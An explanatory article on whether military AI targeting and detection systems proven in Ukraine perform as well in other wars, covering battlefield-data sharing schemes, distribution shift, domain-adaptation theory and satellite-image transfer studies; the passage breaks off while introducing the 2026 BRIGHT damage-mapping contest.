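# Whether AI systems proven in one war perform as well in another

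## What a combat record is and what changes when a system moves

A combat record is the body of facts and claims about how a military system performed in actual operations. Weapons buyers have long valued such records, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many of them have concerned artificial intelligence. Examples include software that finds vehicles in drone video, guides a drone through the last stretch of its flight, maps damaged buildings from satellite images or matches a face against a list. Developers train such software on many thousands of labeled images, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. How well it then performs depends a good deal on how closely new images resemble the training images. A theater is the region and conditions of a war, including its terrain, climate, people, equipment and opponent. Because these differ between wars, a record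 from one theater may be a poor guide to performance in another. The source theater is where a system was trained or proven, and the target theater is where its users move it.

### The trade in wartime data

Much of the present trade starts in Ukraine. In March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution that allows foreign partners and domestic firms to train models on data from the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* presents this as a world first. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) reports that allies and companies had sought such access because models need the data to learn the patterns, shapes and behavior of people and machines on a battlefield.

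The platform for this is Avengers Labs, built by the team behind DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. It holds more than 5 million annotated frames, which are still images from battlefield video with the objects marked and named: tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry, reconnaissance drones and the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Britain became the first foreign partner on September 25, 2026. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the frames. Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases them after a delay to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. Denmark joined in November on similar terms.

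A second arrangement, the Brave1 Dataroom, dates from January 2026 and runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly Shaheds, and is meant to help interceptor drones find and destroy them without a pilot. Gosselin-Malo (2026) explained in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian industry could use it at launch, mainly because the material is sensitive. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access.

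Other footage has left the country. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labeling company in Virginia, added a collection of Ukrainian drone video to the library it offers government and commercial customers, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The collection has more than 500,000 hours of video, and *Automating Drones* (Kertai, 2026) lists its labels as objects, classes of vehicle and activity on the ground. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that NATO and Ukrainian users can obtain it.

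### A model, its data and its name

A buyer in these deals may get a trained model, the data to train one, or a product with a reputation. The sellers make a different claim for each.

The claim made for a trained model is a score. Ukraine's own detection software was trained on the Avengers frames and now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time", by day and by night, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the Avengers data "for decision support and target identification functions". Danish users may train their own models on the platform and use them in Danish systems, but the frames stay on the platform. That arrangement protects Ukrainian soldiers, but a partner who cannot browse the frames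 will struggle to find out how many of them show, say, coastline or dense forest. Partners can also evaluate their models on the platform, though a test on Ukrainian frames only measures performance in Ukraine.

Combat data are promoted as rare and real. The Ukrainian ministry describes a "unique battlefield dataset unavailable anywhere else in the world", and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* calls it a "goldmine of battlefield data". RBC-Ukraine quoted Peter Kant, the founder of Enabled Intelligence, as saying of his company's footage that "it's real — not simulated, not a controlled environment". Combat footage plausibly has an advantage over staged or synthetic images, since it contains smoke, camouflage and bad camera work that a simulator may lack. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*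 says that real-world data significantly improve the accuracy of target recognition, but gives no figures. However, real footage of a Ukrainian field in March is not necessarily relevant to a war elsewhere. A buyer who has the data, rather than just a finished model, can add images from home and train again.

Reputation is the loosest of the three. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian defense minister, Evgeniy Khmara, offering "ready-made solutions proven on the front line" when Denmark signed. Under an earlier agreement between London and Kyiv, British factories will mass-produce drones already proven in Ukraine, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. Such a reputation can attract buyers, and sometimes the product then does well. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo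 beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) describes a British-Ukrainian team beating American firms in a Pentagon drone contest. That result shows success in a second setting, but not in a second war.

A product can also change while keeping its name and reputation. Drone designs in Ukraine reportedly evolve every six weeks. Ukrainian units at first favored small piloted drones with 7-inch propellers and have since moved toward 9- and 10-inch ones that carry more and fly farther, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The drone a buyer receives may therefore differ from the one that earned the combat record. At that pace, even conditions within Ukraine change somewhat between spring and autumn, and the delay on the Avengers data, whatever its length, puts foreign developers a little further behind.

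### What differs between theaters

Some differences are in what the camera records. Terrain and season change the background, so a tank looks different on snow, in a tree line and on sand, and in thermal video a warm engine stands out less against hot ground. Roofs, streets and building materials vary by region, which matters for software that detects damage. Vehicles also vary. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes the Avengers collection as a dataset of Russian military targets, and an army that expects to face Chinese armor or armed pickup trucks would need other examples.

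The equipment that takes and transmits the images can also change. A different camera, a higher flight path or a steeper viewing angle alters every image, even over the same field. Jamming cuts video links and blocks satellite navigation, and opponents jam on different frequencies and at different strengths. British officials want firms on Avengers to build drones that keep working without communications or satellite navigation, so Ukraine's experience of jamming matters to them as much as its pictures of tanks.

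The people present also differ. Most civilians have fled the area near a static front, whereas in a city they make up nearly everyone in view. Opponents differ in how they disperse, hide vehicles and build decoys, and they change these habits once they learn what the software detects. A detector's record may also depend on experienced operators who discarded its mistakes and on rules that required a second look before a strike. A new owner with less practice or looser rules, given the same alerts, may act on mistakes that the original users would have caught.

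One British pilot project changes nearly all of this at once. It combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fiber-optic cables into a sensor, and its first use is to guard a defense site in the United Kingdom against protestors and people gathering intelligence. The government suggests airports, prisons, railways and energy plants as later sites. The soil, the traffic, the people near the cable and the proper response to those people are all different from what they would be on a battlefield. The project may still work well, but a record from Ukraine is little help in predicting how often it will mistake a passerby for an intruder.

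### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, notes that developers often assume training, testing and later use all draw on the same distribution. A safety claim then holds only for the conditions the designers specified, known as the operational design domain. The review's civilian example is a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ from what its designers expected.

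Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of shift. In the notation, *x* is the input, such as an image, *y* is the right answer, and *p* is a probability.

- In a **covariate shift** the inputs look different, but the right answer for any given input stays the same: *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)*, the probability of an answer given the input, does not. A model learns tanks on green farmland and then meets tanks in desert dust. They are still tanks, and a person would say so at once, but the model may have come to rely on the contrast with the grass.
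- In a **label shift** the proportions of the classes change, while each class looks as it did before: *p(y)* changes and *p(x|y)* does not. Half the vehicles on a road behind the front may be military, against one in twenty on a road in a country at peace. Hodge and colleagues also put under this heading the arrival of a class that the training data lacked, for instance a type of launcher that nobody used in the source theater.
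- In a **concept shift** the same input calls for a different answer: *p(x)* stays put and *p(y|x)* changes. Over Ukraine an interceptor drone can treat the triangular outline of a Shahed as hostile. Where its own side flies drones of that shape, the identical image means hold fire.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More varied pictures help against a covariate shift, but no number of them helps against a concept shift until someone changes the labels. A label shift can make a model's alerts useless even if the model still distinguishes the classes as well as before. A move from one war to another usually brings a mix of these shifts, and knowing the country isn't enough to predict which will dominate.

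Data from the source theater can also have gaps. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers often lack examples of events that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to record. Combat footage presumably has such gaps, since it comes only from places where drones flew and from flights whose video got through.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Four measures recur in the evidence on these systems. The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, using the formula 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate). It is low whenever either precision or detection rate is low.

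The table gives invented counts for a detector that examines 1,000 vehicles in each of two theaters. The detector tells military from civilian vehicles equally well in both. Only the mix of vehicles on the road changes, which makes this a pure label shift.

| | Source theater | Target theater |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 500 | 50 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 350 | 35 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 500 | 950 |
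| Civilian vehicles flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 87.5% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Seven in eight alerts are correct in the source theater, but nearly three in four are for civilian vehicles in the target theater, even though the software is no worse at its task.

The Ukrainian figure of 70% is a detection rate. The ministry published it without a false-alarm rate, a precision figure or a description of the test. A detection rate alone is easy to raise. Users can catch more targets by lowering the detector's threshold, the score above which it reports a find, but this also produces more false alarms. Calculating a share of "all enemy targets" also requires counting the targets the software missed, and any that the human checkers missed too would be absent from the count.

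Which measure matters most depends on how the system is used. The ministry describes two common uses of models trained on Avengers data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself only through the final approach, so a false alarm elsewhere in the picture does little harm. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions. For this second use, precision in the new theater is almost all that matters, but the published record doesn't include it.

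A direct answer would require running the same version of a system, at the same threshold, in two theaters and counting its errors in both. Such measurements are scarce in public for military systems, partly because of secrecy. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026) that images used for training and evaluation could expose areas of operation, tactics and targeting. Most of the available evidence is therefore indirect. Mathematicians have worked out what a score in one place can guarantee about performance in another. Researchers have trained models on satellite and radar images of some places and tested them on others, mostly with civilian data, and large trials have compared face recognition across populations. Soldiers, companies and reporters have described systems that moved between wars,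 usually without counts of errors. Armed forces also run operational tests, in which typical users try a system under conditions meant to resemble real use, but they publish only part of the results.

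## What theory says a record in one place can show about another

Before a purchase, a buyer has at best a set of images from the source theater, with the right answers and the detector's answers attached, and a large stock of unlabeled images from the target theater. Statisticians use the term "domain adaptation" for the problem of applying what is known about the first theater to the second. How much a buyer can infer depends on what changed between the theaters.

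The probability of meeting an input *x* together with a right answer *y* splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

*p(x, y)* = *p(x)* × *p(y|x)* = *p(y)* × *p(x|y)*

In a covariate shift *p(y|x)* stays the same, and in a label shift *p(x|y)* does. An analyst can carry the unchanged factor over from the source and correct for the other one. After a concept shift, the analyst cannot get the new *p(y|x)* from the source data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) treats a change in the whole of *p(x, y)* as the most general and difficult case, and a move between wars is probably often a change of this kind.

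### Reweighting a record

Suppose a detector gets 5% of vehicles wrong in open fields and 25% wrong under trees. If 80% of the source images show open fields and the rest show trees, its overall error there is 9%. If only 30% of the target images show open fields, its overall error is 19%, even though the detector and the difficulty of each kind of scene haven't changed.

Reweighting applies this arithmetic to every kind of input. As Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, each source case counts in proportion to

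*w(x)* = *pₜ(x)* ÷ *pₛ(x)*,

where *pₜ* and *pₛ* are the probabilities in the target and source. The average of the weighted errors then estimates the error in the target theater. In the example, woodland scenes get a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 and open fields get 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375.

To reweight a system's results for a new theater, the buyer needs those results broken down by condition and the mix of conditions in the new theater, which unlabeled images can supply. The buyer also needs a good reason to think that each condition, such as woodland, is as hard for the system in the new place as in the old one. A single published figure, such as the 70% detection rate for Ukraine's software, can't be reweighted because it isn't broken down by condition.

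Under a label shift the weights are *pₜ(y)* ÷ *pₛ(y)*, the change in how common each class is. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a program that reads chest X-rays. In an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on the image. They prove that the model's rates within each class, including its detection and false-alarm rates, stay the same under such a shift. Precision can change because it also depends on how common targets are, so the buyer has to find that out for the new theater.

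Reweighting the source cases cannot correct for concept shift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. If a system moves to a theater where drones with the Shahed's outline are friendly, that outline is still labeled hostile in the source cases.

An analyst can't tell from the images alone which correction to use. Suppose that half the trucks in the source theater are military, and that tarpaulins cover 80% of the military trucks and 20% of the civilian ones. A crude detector flags every covered truck, so 80% of its alerts are correct. In the target theater, 26% of trucks have tarpaulins. Under the covariate-shift assumption, a covered truck is as likely to be military as before, so precision stays at 80%. Under the label-shift assumption, military and civilian drivers each use tarpaulins as often as before, so only 10% of the trucks are military and precision falls to 31%.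 Both assumptions fit the source data and the unlabeled photographs from the target theater.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an analyst can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in a new setting only if the analyst's assumptions determine *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the input, in that setting. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift between settings.

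### The same detector where targets are rare

Take a detector that finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 2% of other objects. If *π* is the share of objects that are targets, then

precision = 0.9*π* ÷ (0.9*π* + 0.02(1 − *π*)).

The table applies the formula to 10,000 objects.

| | 1 in 10 is a target | 1 in 200 is a target | 1 in 200, false alarms doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
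| Targets flagged | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Other objects flagged | 180 | 199 | 398 |
| Precision | 83% | 18% | 10% |

The change from the first column to the second is a pure label shift, and it causes most of the drop in the share of flagged objects that are real targets. To get that share back to 83% where 1 object in 200 is a target, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%. In the last column, the detector also flags 4% of harmless objects instead of 2%, perhaps because the farm machinery in the target theater looks more like armor.

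Lipton and colleagues also show how to estimate the new share of targets without labels. In the second column, the detector flags 244 objects in 10,000, or 2.44%. Since it flags 90% of targets and 2% of everything else, the share of targets must be (2.44 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), which is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The method works only if every class in the target theater occurred in the source, the detector responds differently to different classes, and each class looks as it did before.

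The third condition fails in the last column, but an analyst can't tell this from the alerts alone. The detector now flags 443 objects. An analyst who applies the same formula concludes that 2.8% of objects are targets, more than five times the true share, and that precision is 56% when it is really 10%. Checking a few dozen alerts by hand would reveal the mistake.

### Conditions that never occurred in the source theater

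Reweighting divides by *pₛ(x)*, so it fails wherever *pₛ(x)* is zero. If it never snowed in the source theater, no weighting of the existing images can replace the missing images of snow. The method requires the target theater's support, the set of inputs that can occur there, to lie inside the source's.

Reweighting is also unreliable when very few source cases resemble the target cases. If 3 source images in 10,000 show snow and every target image does, those three images carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate is about as reliable as one based on three cases. *Mandoline* (2021) demonstrates this with synthetic data in which all 10,000 target cases had a certain feature and very few of the 10,000 source cases did. When the feature was rare enough in the source, the reweighted estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected source figure.

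Whether images from two theaters overlap depends partly on how an analyst describes them. No two frames of drone video are identical, so the theaters share nothing when compared pixel by pixel, and the analyst has to compare them on a few features, such as terrain, season and altitude. A coarse description makes the overlap look complete but can leave out what makes a scene hard. Johansson and colleagues show that *p(y|x)* can be stable for the full input and still change when the input is reduced to a summary.

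A practical check is to count combinations of conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure of the share of combinations met in operation that never occurred in training. If the target theater has twelve pairings of terrain and season and three are missing from the training data, the measure is 25%. A buyer can use this check to find the conditions the record doesn't cover, but not to predict how many errors the system will make in them.

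Outside the overlap, concept shift is hard to define. To measure it, an analyst compares the right answer for an input in the source theater with the right answer in the target. If the input never occurs in the source theater, there is no source answer to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure can then take any value, which makes older error bounds that depend on it loose and impossible to estimate. The paper's replacement pairs each target input mostly with similar source inputs and compares the answers across the pairs. An analyst can calculate this, but only with labels from both theaters. The paper's error bound based on this measure assumes that the model's output changes gradually from one input to a similar one.

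### A ceiling on the target error

Another approach is to ask how bad the target error could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known answer:

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + *λ*

The **source error** is the share of wrong answers in the source theater. It counts both misses and false alarms, so a detection rate alone is not enough to calculate even this term.

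The **distance** *d* measures how differently the two sets of inputs could affect models of the kind in use. Any two models that one design could produce, such as two settings of the same neural network, disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all such pairs. Analysts can estimate it without labels by training a second model to tell which theater an image comes from. If a suitable model does little better than chance, the distance is small.

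The **joint error** *λ* is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single model the design could produce would have. If the same picture calls for opposite answers in the two theaters, every model is wrong in one of them, so *λ* is large.

With a source error of 5%, a half-distance of 10 points and a *λ* of 4%, the target error is at most 19%, though it could still be 5%. If the second model can separate the two theaters' images perfectly, as it might with Ukrainian farmland and open desert, half of *d* can reach 1, or 100 points. The upper limit on target error then exceeds 100%, so the buyer learns nothing from it, including whether the system will fail.

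The ceiling is also too loose to be worth calculating for a real product. When analysts estimate *d* from samples, the theorem adds a margin that grows with the complexity of the design. With a million images from each theater and 95% confidence, a design that scores 1,000 on the theorem's complexity scale has a margin of about 68 percentage points. Modern image networks generally score far higher. The formula is mainly useful for separating what a buyer can measure from what the buyer must assume.

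*λ* has to be assumed, because it includes an error rate in the target theater, which nobody can calculate without target labels. Johansson and colleagues construct a case that shows the danger. In a military version of it, every tank in the source images stands on mud and every tractor on tarmac, while in the target theater the reverse is true. A model that classifies by the vehicle and one that classifies by the ground both score perfectly in the source, but in the target the first is always right and the second always wrong. If each model keeps only the feature it uses, the two theaters look identical through either model, so the measured distance between them is zero in both cases.

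### Why cleverer methods don't remove the gap

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can, in general, do without the unknown term. It considers three assumptions: that the distance between the theaters is small, that some model does well in both, and that the right answer for a given input stays the same. The first two together are enough for learning to succeed, but neither is enough when combined only with the third.

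Their simplest example puts the inputs on a line. Source inputs sit at the odd-numbered marks and all have the answer 0, while target inputs sit at the even-numbered marks and all have the answer 1. Because the marks alternate, the distance between the two sets is tiny. No input occurs in both sets, so no input's answer changes between them, and the covariate-shift assumption holds. Yet a simple model that fits the source perfectly is wrong on nearly every target input.

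The theorems extend this to any learning method and any amount of data. If either the small distance or the good joint model is missing, there are cases where the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half the target inputs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also shows that reweighting can make results worse. It describes two tasks with the same labeled source data and the same unlabeled target inputs, but with opposite target answers. In the first, plain training on the source gets everything in the target wrong and reweighting gets nearly everything right. In the second, plain training succeeds and reweighting fails almost completely. A developer who has only those data cannot tell which task is the real one.

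These are worst cases, and real theaters aren't designed to make prediction fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adaptation clearly works in practice. But they also observe that the same exact input hardly ever appears in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the covariate-shift assumption. This applies directly to drone video. Source footage and unlabeled target footage can neither confirm nor refute a seller's claim that "a tank is a tank everywhere."

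More data of the same kind only partly solves the problem. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) find that even under strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. However, most of those examples can be unlabeled, and unlabeled images are much cheaper to obtain.

### Faults a record can have at home

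The source error is often unknown for combat records, though the discussion so far has treated it as known. Two faults can make a record misleading even about the theater it comes from.

Selective reporting can make a weapon's record look better than it is. Suppose a drone flies 1,000 attacks and hits its target in 400 of them. Its users publish video of 90% of the hits and 10% of the misses. The public then sees 360 hits and 60 misses, an apparent success rate of 86% when the real one is 40%. If the real rate halved to 20%, publishing the same shares of hits and misses would still produce an apparent rate of 69%.

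Choosing the product with the best record is also a form of selection. If twenty drone models each hit half the time and fly twenty missions, the luckiest will typically score about 14 hits, or 70%, and its maker can advertise the best record. In a new theater it will go back to hitting half the time, even if conditions are the same.

Statisticians call a related problem selective labels. For example, doctors learn whether a patient had a disease mainly when someone ordered a test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to correct for selective labels and covariate shift together. The analyst gives each recorded case the usual weight, *pₜ(x)* ÷ *pₛ(x)*, then divides that weight by the probability that a case of that kind enters the record. In tests that included hospital records, this estimator tracked the true target error better than methods that corrected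 for only one problem.

The correction rests on four conditions:

- Among cases with the same known features, whether an outcome enters the record doesn't depend on what the outcome was.
- The right answer for a given input is stable between source and target.
- Every kind of case has some chance of entering the record.
- The source covers the conditions of the target.

Nobody can test the first two directly from the data. The drone example violates the first, because users choose which videos to publish by their result. An analyst who knew the publication rates for hits and misses could recover the true totals of 400 hits (360 ÷ 0.9) and 600 misses (60 ÷ 0.1). But someone has to count the misses to learn their publication rate, so a log of every launch is more useful to a buyer than any amount of selected footage.

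A record can become outdated because it describes the period in which its users collected it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changes between training and use from changes during use, and note that both can occur together. They study software that learns by trial and error, but the distinction applies to any fielded system. One cause they discuss for change during use is that other actors alter their behavior, which an opponent in war has strong reason to do.

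Averages hide this decline. If a detector finds 90% of targets in January and loses five percentage points a month, it finds 35% in December, but its average for the year is 62.5%. A sensible buyer would ask for monthly figures, especially the most recent. Hodge and colleagues similarly say that the safety case for safety-critical systems in general should include evidence that they will keep working safely throughout their service.

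Unlike the weather, an adapting opponent looks for the conditions in which a detector fails and tries to create them. An estimate that weights the detector's results by how common each condition used to be will then be too optimistic, because the opponent makes the hard conditions more common. Jamming is the best-documented example from recent wars. But when a system moves to a new war, an opponent who hasn't yet studied it may be easier to find than the old one, at least for a while.

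### When a record is informative

A combat record can still be useful evidence about performance elsewhere. A running engine is usually warmer than its surroundings, and a howitzer's outline doesn't depend on the country it stands in. Where a detector relies on properties like these, the right answer for a given image should be stable and *λ* should be small. Ben-David and colleagues make the same case for language software, which can move between kinds of text because grammar and the names of things stay largely the same. When *λ* is small, the bound on error in the new place depends mainly on the source error and the distance, and a buyer can measure both.

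Broad training data help by enlarging the support, the range of conditions the data cover, so a visible difference between theaters is less alarming than it seems. Johansson and colleagues compare two invented problems, one in which the source covers every target condition but in different proportions, and another in which part of the target lies outside the source. A common distance measure rates the first pair as further apart, although only the first lets an analyst estimate the target error reliably. A record mostly from farmland may therefore be a fair guide to how a detector will perform in a desert theater, provided the data also include plenty of desert. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) shows that where the supports coincide, an analyst can also put an upper bound on a quantity related to *λ*, using source data and a measure of how far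 the two distributions differ.

Estimates without target labels can also work well in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a simple method based on the model's confidence in each answer. If the model is right on 90% of source images, they find the confidence level that 90% of source images exceed. If only 75% of target images exceed that level, they predict an accuracy of 75%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. The method would miss the case of the friendly drone with the hostile outline, since the model would be just as confident about that image as before. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) applies a related idea to a detector trained to find aircraft in images of Southern California and then used on images of Northern California.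 The measured distance between the two sets of unlabeled images suggested a slight drop in accuracy, which did occur.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may underperform in tropical or East Asian settings. As developers keep tuning it to the place where it is in use, it can get worse in places that its training once covered. They did not measure this effect, but their argument suggests that long service in one war could make a system less portable. A system may also cope with one kind of change but not another, such as a drone that withstands jamming but fails with a new camera. In the experiments of Wibowo and colleagues, no learning method came out best under every change they tried.

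A system's record in one war is informative about another when the same image calls for the same answer in both, and when the first war included the second's conditions often enough to measure performance under each. The users must also have counted failures as carefully as successes. The version on sale must be the one they used, and opponents' habits must not have changed much since. These requirements seem more likely to be met for an interceptor that looks for a hot engine against the sky than for software that has to tell fighters from civilians on a street.

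A buyer can check the overlap with unlabeled images and the counting with complete logs, but needs labeled examples from the target theater to check whether the answers are stable. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies software that returns a short list of possible labels for each input and is meant to be reliable for every class, including rare ones. It proves that without an assumption linking source and target, even unlimited unlabeled inputs cannot show where to set the threshold for each class. In the paper's experiments, thresholds from the source sometimes worked after a shift and sometimes failed, and good averages could hide severe failures in particular classes. A labeled sample from the target can show where to set the thresholds, though halving the tolerated error takes about four times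 as many labels.

Ben-David and colleagues also analyze training on such a sample together with the source data, giving the few target examples more weight than the many source examples. The best weighting depends on the distance between the theaters and on how much data the developer has from each. With that weighting, the guarantee is at least as strong as with the target examples alone.

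## Experiments with satellite images of unfamiliar places and disasters

Much of the public evidence on how well software works in a new place comes from satellite images. Researchers can collect labeled images from dozens of countries, withhold some countries or disasters from the developers, and test the finished models on those. Most of this work is civilian, with models that recognize types of building, estimate a village's wealth or map earthquake damage. Damage mapping is the closest to military use, since armies and aid agencies need similar maps in a war.

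A buyer can use each study to check how far accuracy falls in a new place and whether the model that scores best at home is still the best there. "At home" means on new images from the places or events that supplied the model's training data. If every model gets worse but their order stays the same, a buyer can still use combat records to choose the right product, although the accuracy figures in those records will be too high.

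### Land use and village wealth

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the test cases differ from the training cases in realistic ways. One contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The researchers trained models on about 77,000 images of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, all from before 2013. They then tested the models on other locations in the same regions, using images from the same years and images from 2016 onward.

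Average accuracy was 59.7% on the earlier images and 53.0% on the later ones. Accuracy in the worst region fell by 26 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%. The worst region in the later images was Africa, where the models' accuracy fell by nearly 37 points, from 69.1%. In the other four regions, it fell by between 3 and 11 points.

The training data included African images, so these figures reflect a change of period as well as region, but not a move to an unseen place. The gap between regions was large only on newer images. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over those years. Africa also has a different mix of categories, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes (a label shift). A shortage of training images can't fully explain the gap, because Oceania had even fewer and its accuracy fell much less.

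A lower score can also mean that the new images are harder. Software that counts heads of wheat, to use the researchers' example, will do worse where farmers plant more densely, even if it was trained on those fields. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of images, half of them from the later period, and gave it the same test. It scored 48.6% in the worst region, 16.3 points more than the model trained only on old images. Suitable training data could therefore recover well over half of the 26 points. The rest may come from harder images, so a buyer who retrains a system for a new theater may not recover it.

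Another WILDS dataset does hold out whole countries. It pairs satellite images of nearly 20,000 African villages with surveys of household assets. Models were trained on images from 13 or 14 countries and then estimated wealth in others. The correlation between estimated and surveyed wealth fell only slightly, from 0.82 in the training countries to 0.78 in the new ones. But much of that correlation comes from telling towns apart from countryside. When the two were measured separately, the lower of their correlations fell from 0.57 to 0.45. A possible reason is concept shift, in which the same sight means different things in different places. A metal roof in place of thatch is a sign of a wealthier household in Kenya and Uganda, but it may be a sign of a poorer one in another country.

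WILDS can't show how common such losses are, because its designers deliberately chose datasets where performance fell sharply. They left out datasets where performance changed little, including one of street scenes from different locations for self-driving cars.

### When scores at home predicted scores elsewhere

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied the second question by training more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data similar to its training data against its accuracy on data that differed from it. For the WILDS land-use images, the points for 162 models lay almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the later images (*R²* = 0.984). For several collections of everyday photographs, *R²* was above 0.99.

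The line was below the diagonal, so models did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of home data moved it along the line rather than off it. The line predicts results much more tightly than the theoretical ceiling on target error, which allows almost any error below it. On this evidence, a buyer who picked the best model at home would also have picked roughly the best one for the later images.

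The line is straight only after the accuracies are transformed. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain from 97% to 98% is harder to achieve than one from 60% to 61%. The probit function, written *Φ⁻¹*, corrects for this by converting a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Each image is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and the images of two classes form two round clouds. In the new place the distance between the clouds changes by a factor *α* and their spread changes by a factor *γ*. The clouds also shift in some random direction. For a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between the clouds, the researchers prove that

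*Φ⁻¹*(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (*α* ÷ *γ*) × *Φ⁻¹*(accuracy at home).

If the clouds move closer together (*α* = 0.7) but keep the same spread, a model that is 84% accurate at home is about 76% accurate elsewhere, and one that is 98% accurate at home is about 92% accurate elsewhere. The random shift hardly matters, because in a space with so many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the model's boundary.

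That argument depends on the direction being independent of the models, which is true for a hurricane. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, as an army can after capturing a drone and studying its software.

Some of the real tests also did not follow the pattern. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, *R²* was 0.54 among models trained from scratch. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital, so their accuracy at the original hospitals was almost useless for choosing among them.

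### The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge

The BRIGHT Challenge, a public contest in mapping building damage, produced a very different result from the experiments with land-use images. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. Teams received an ordinary satellite photograph from before each disaster and a radar image from after it. Radar works at night and through cloud and smoke, but its images are harder to interpret. The software had to find and outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed.

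Teams trained their models on images of about 245,000 labeled buildings from 14 events, including earthquakes, floods, wildfires, explosions and an armed conflict. For about six weeks, they could also check their scores on hidden images from the same events, up to 20 times a day. The final test used two disasters from 2025 that were not in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. Forty-six teams took part in the final test.

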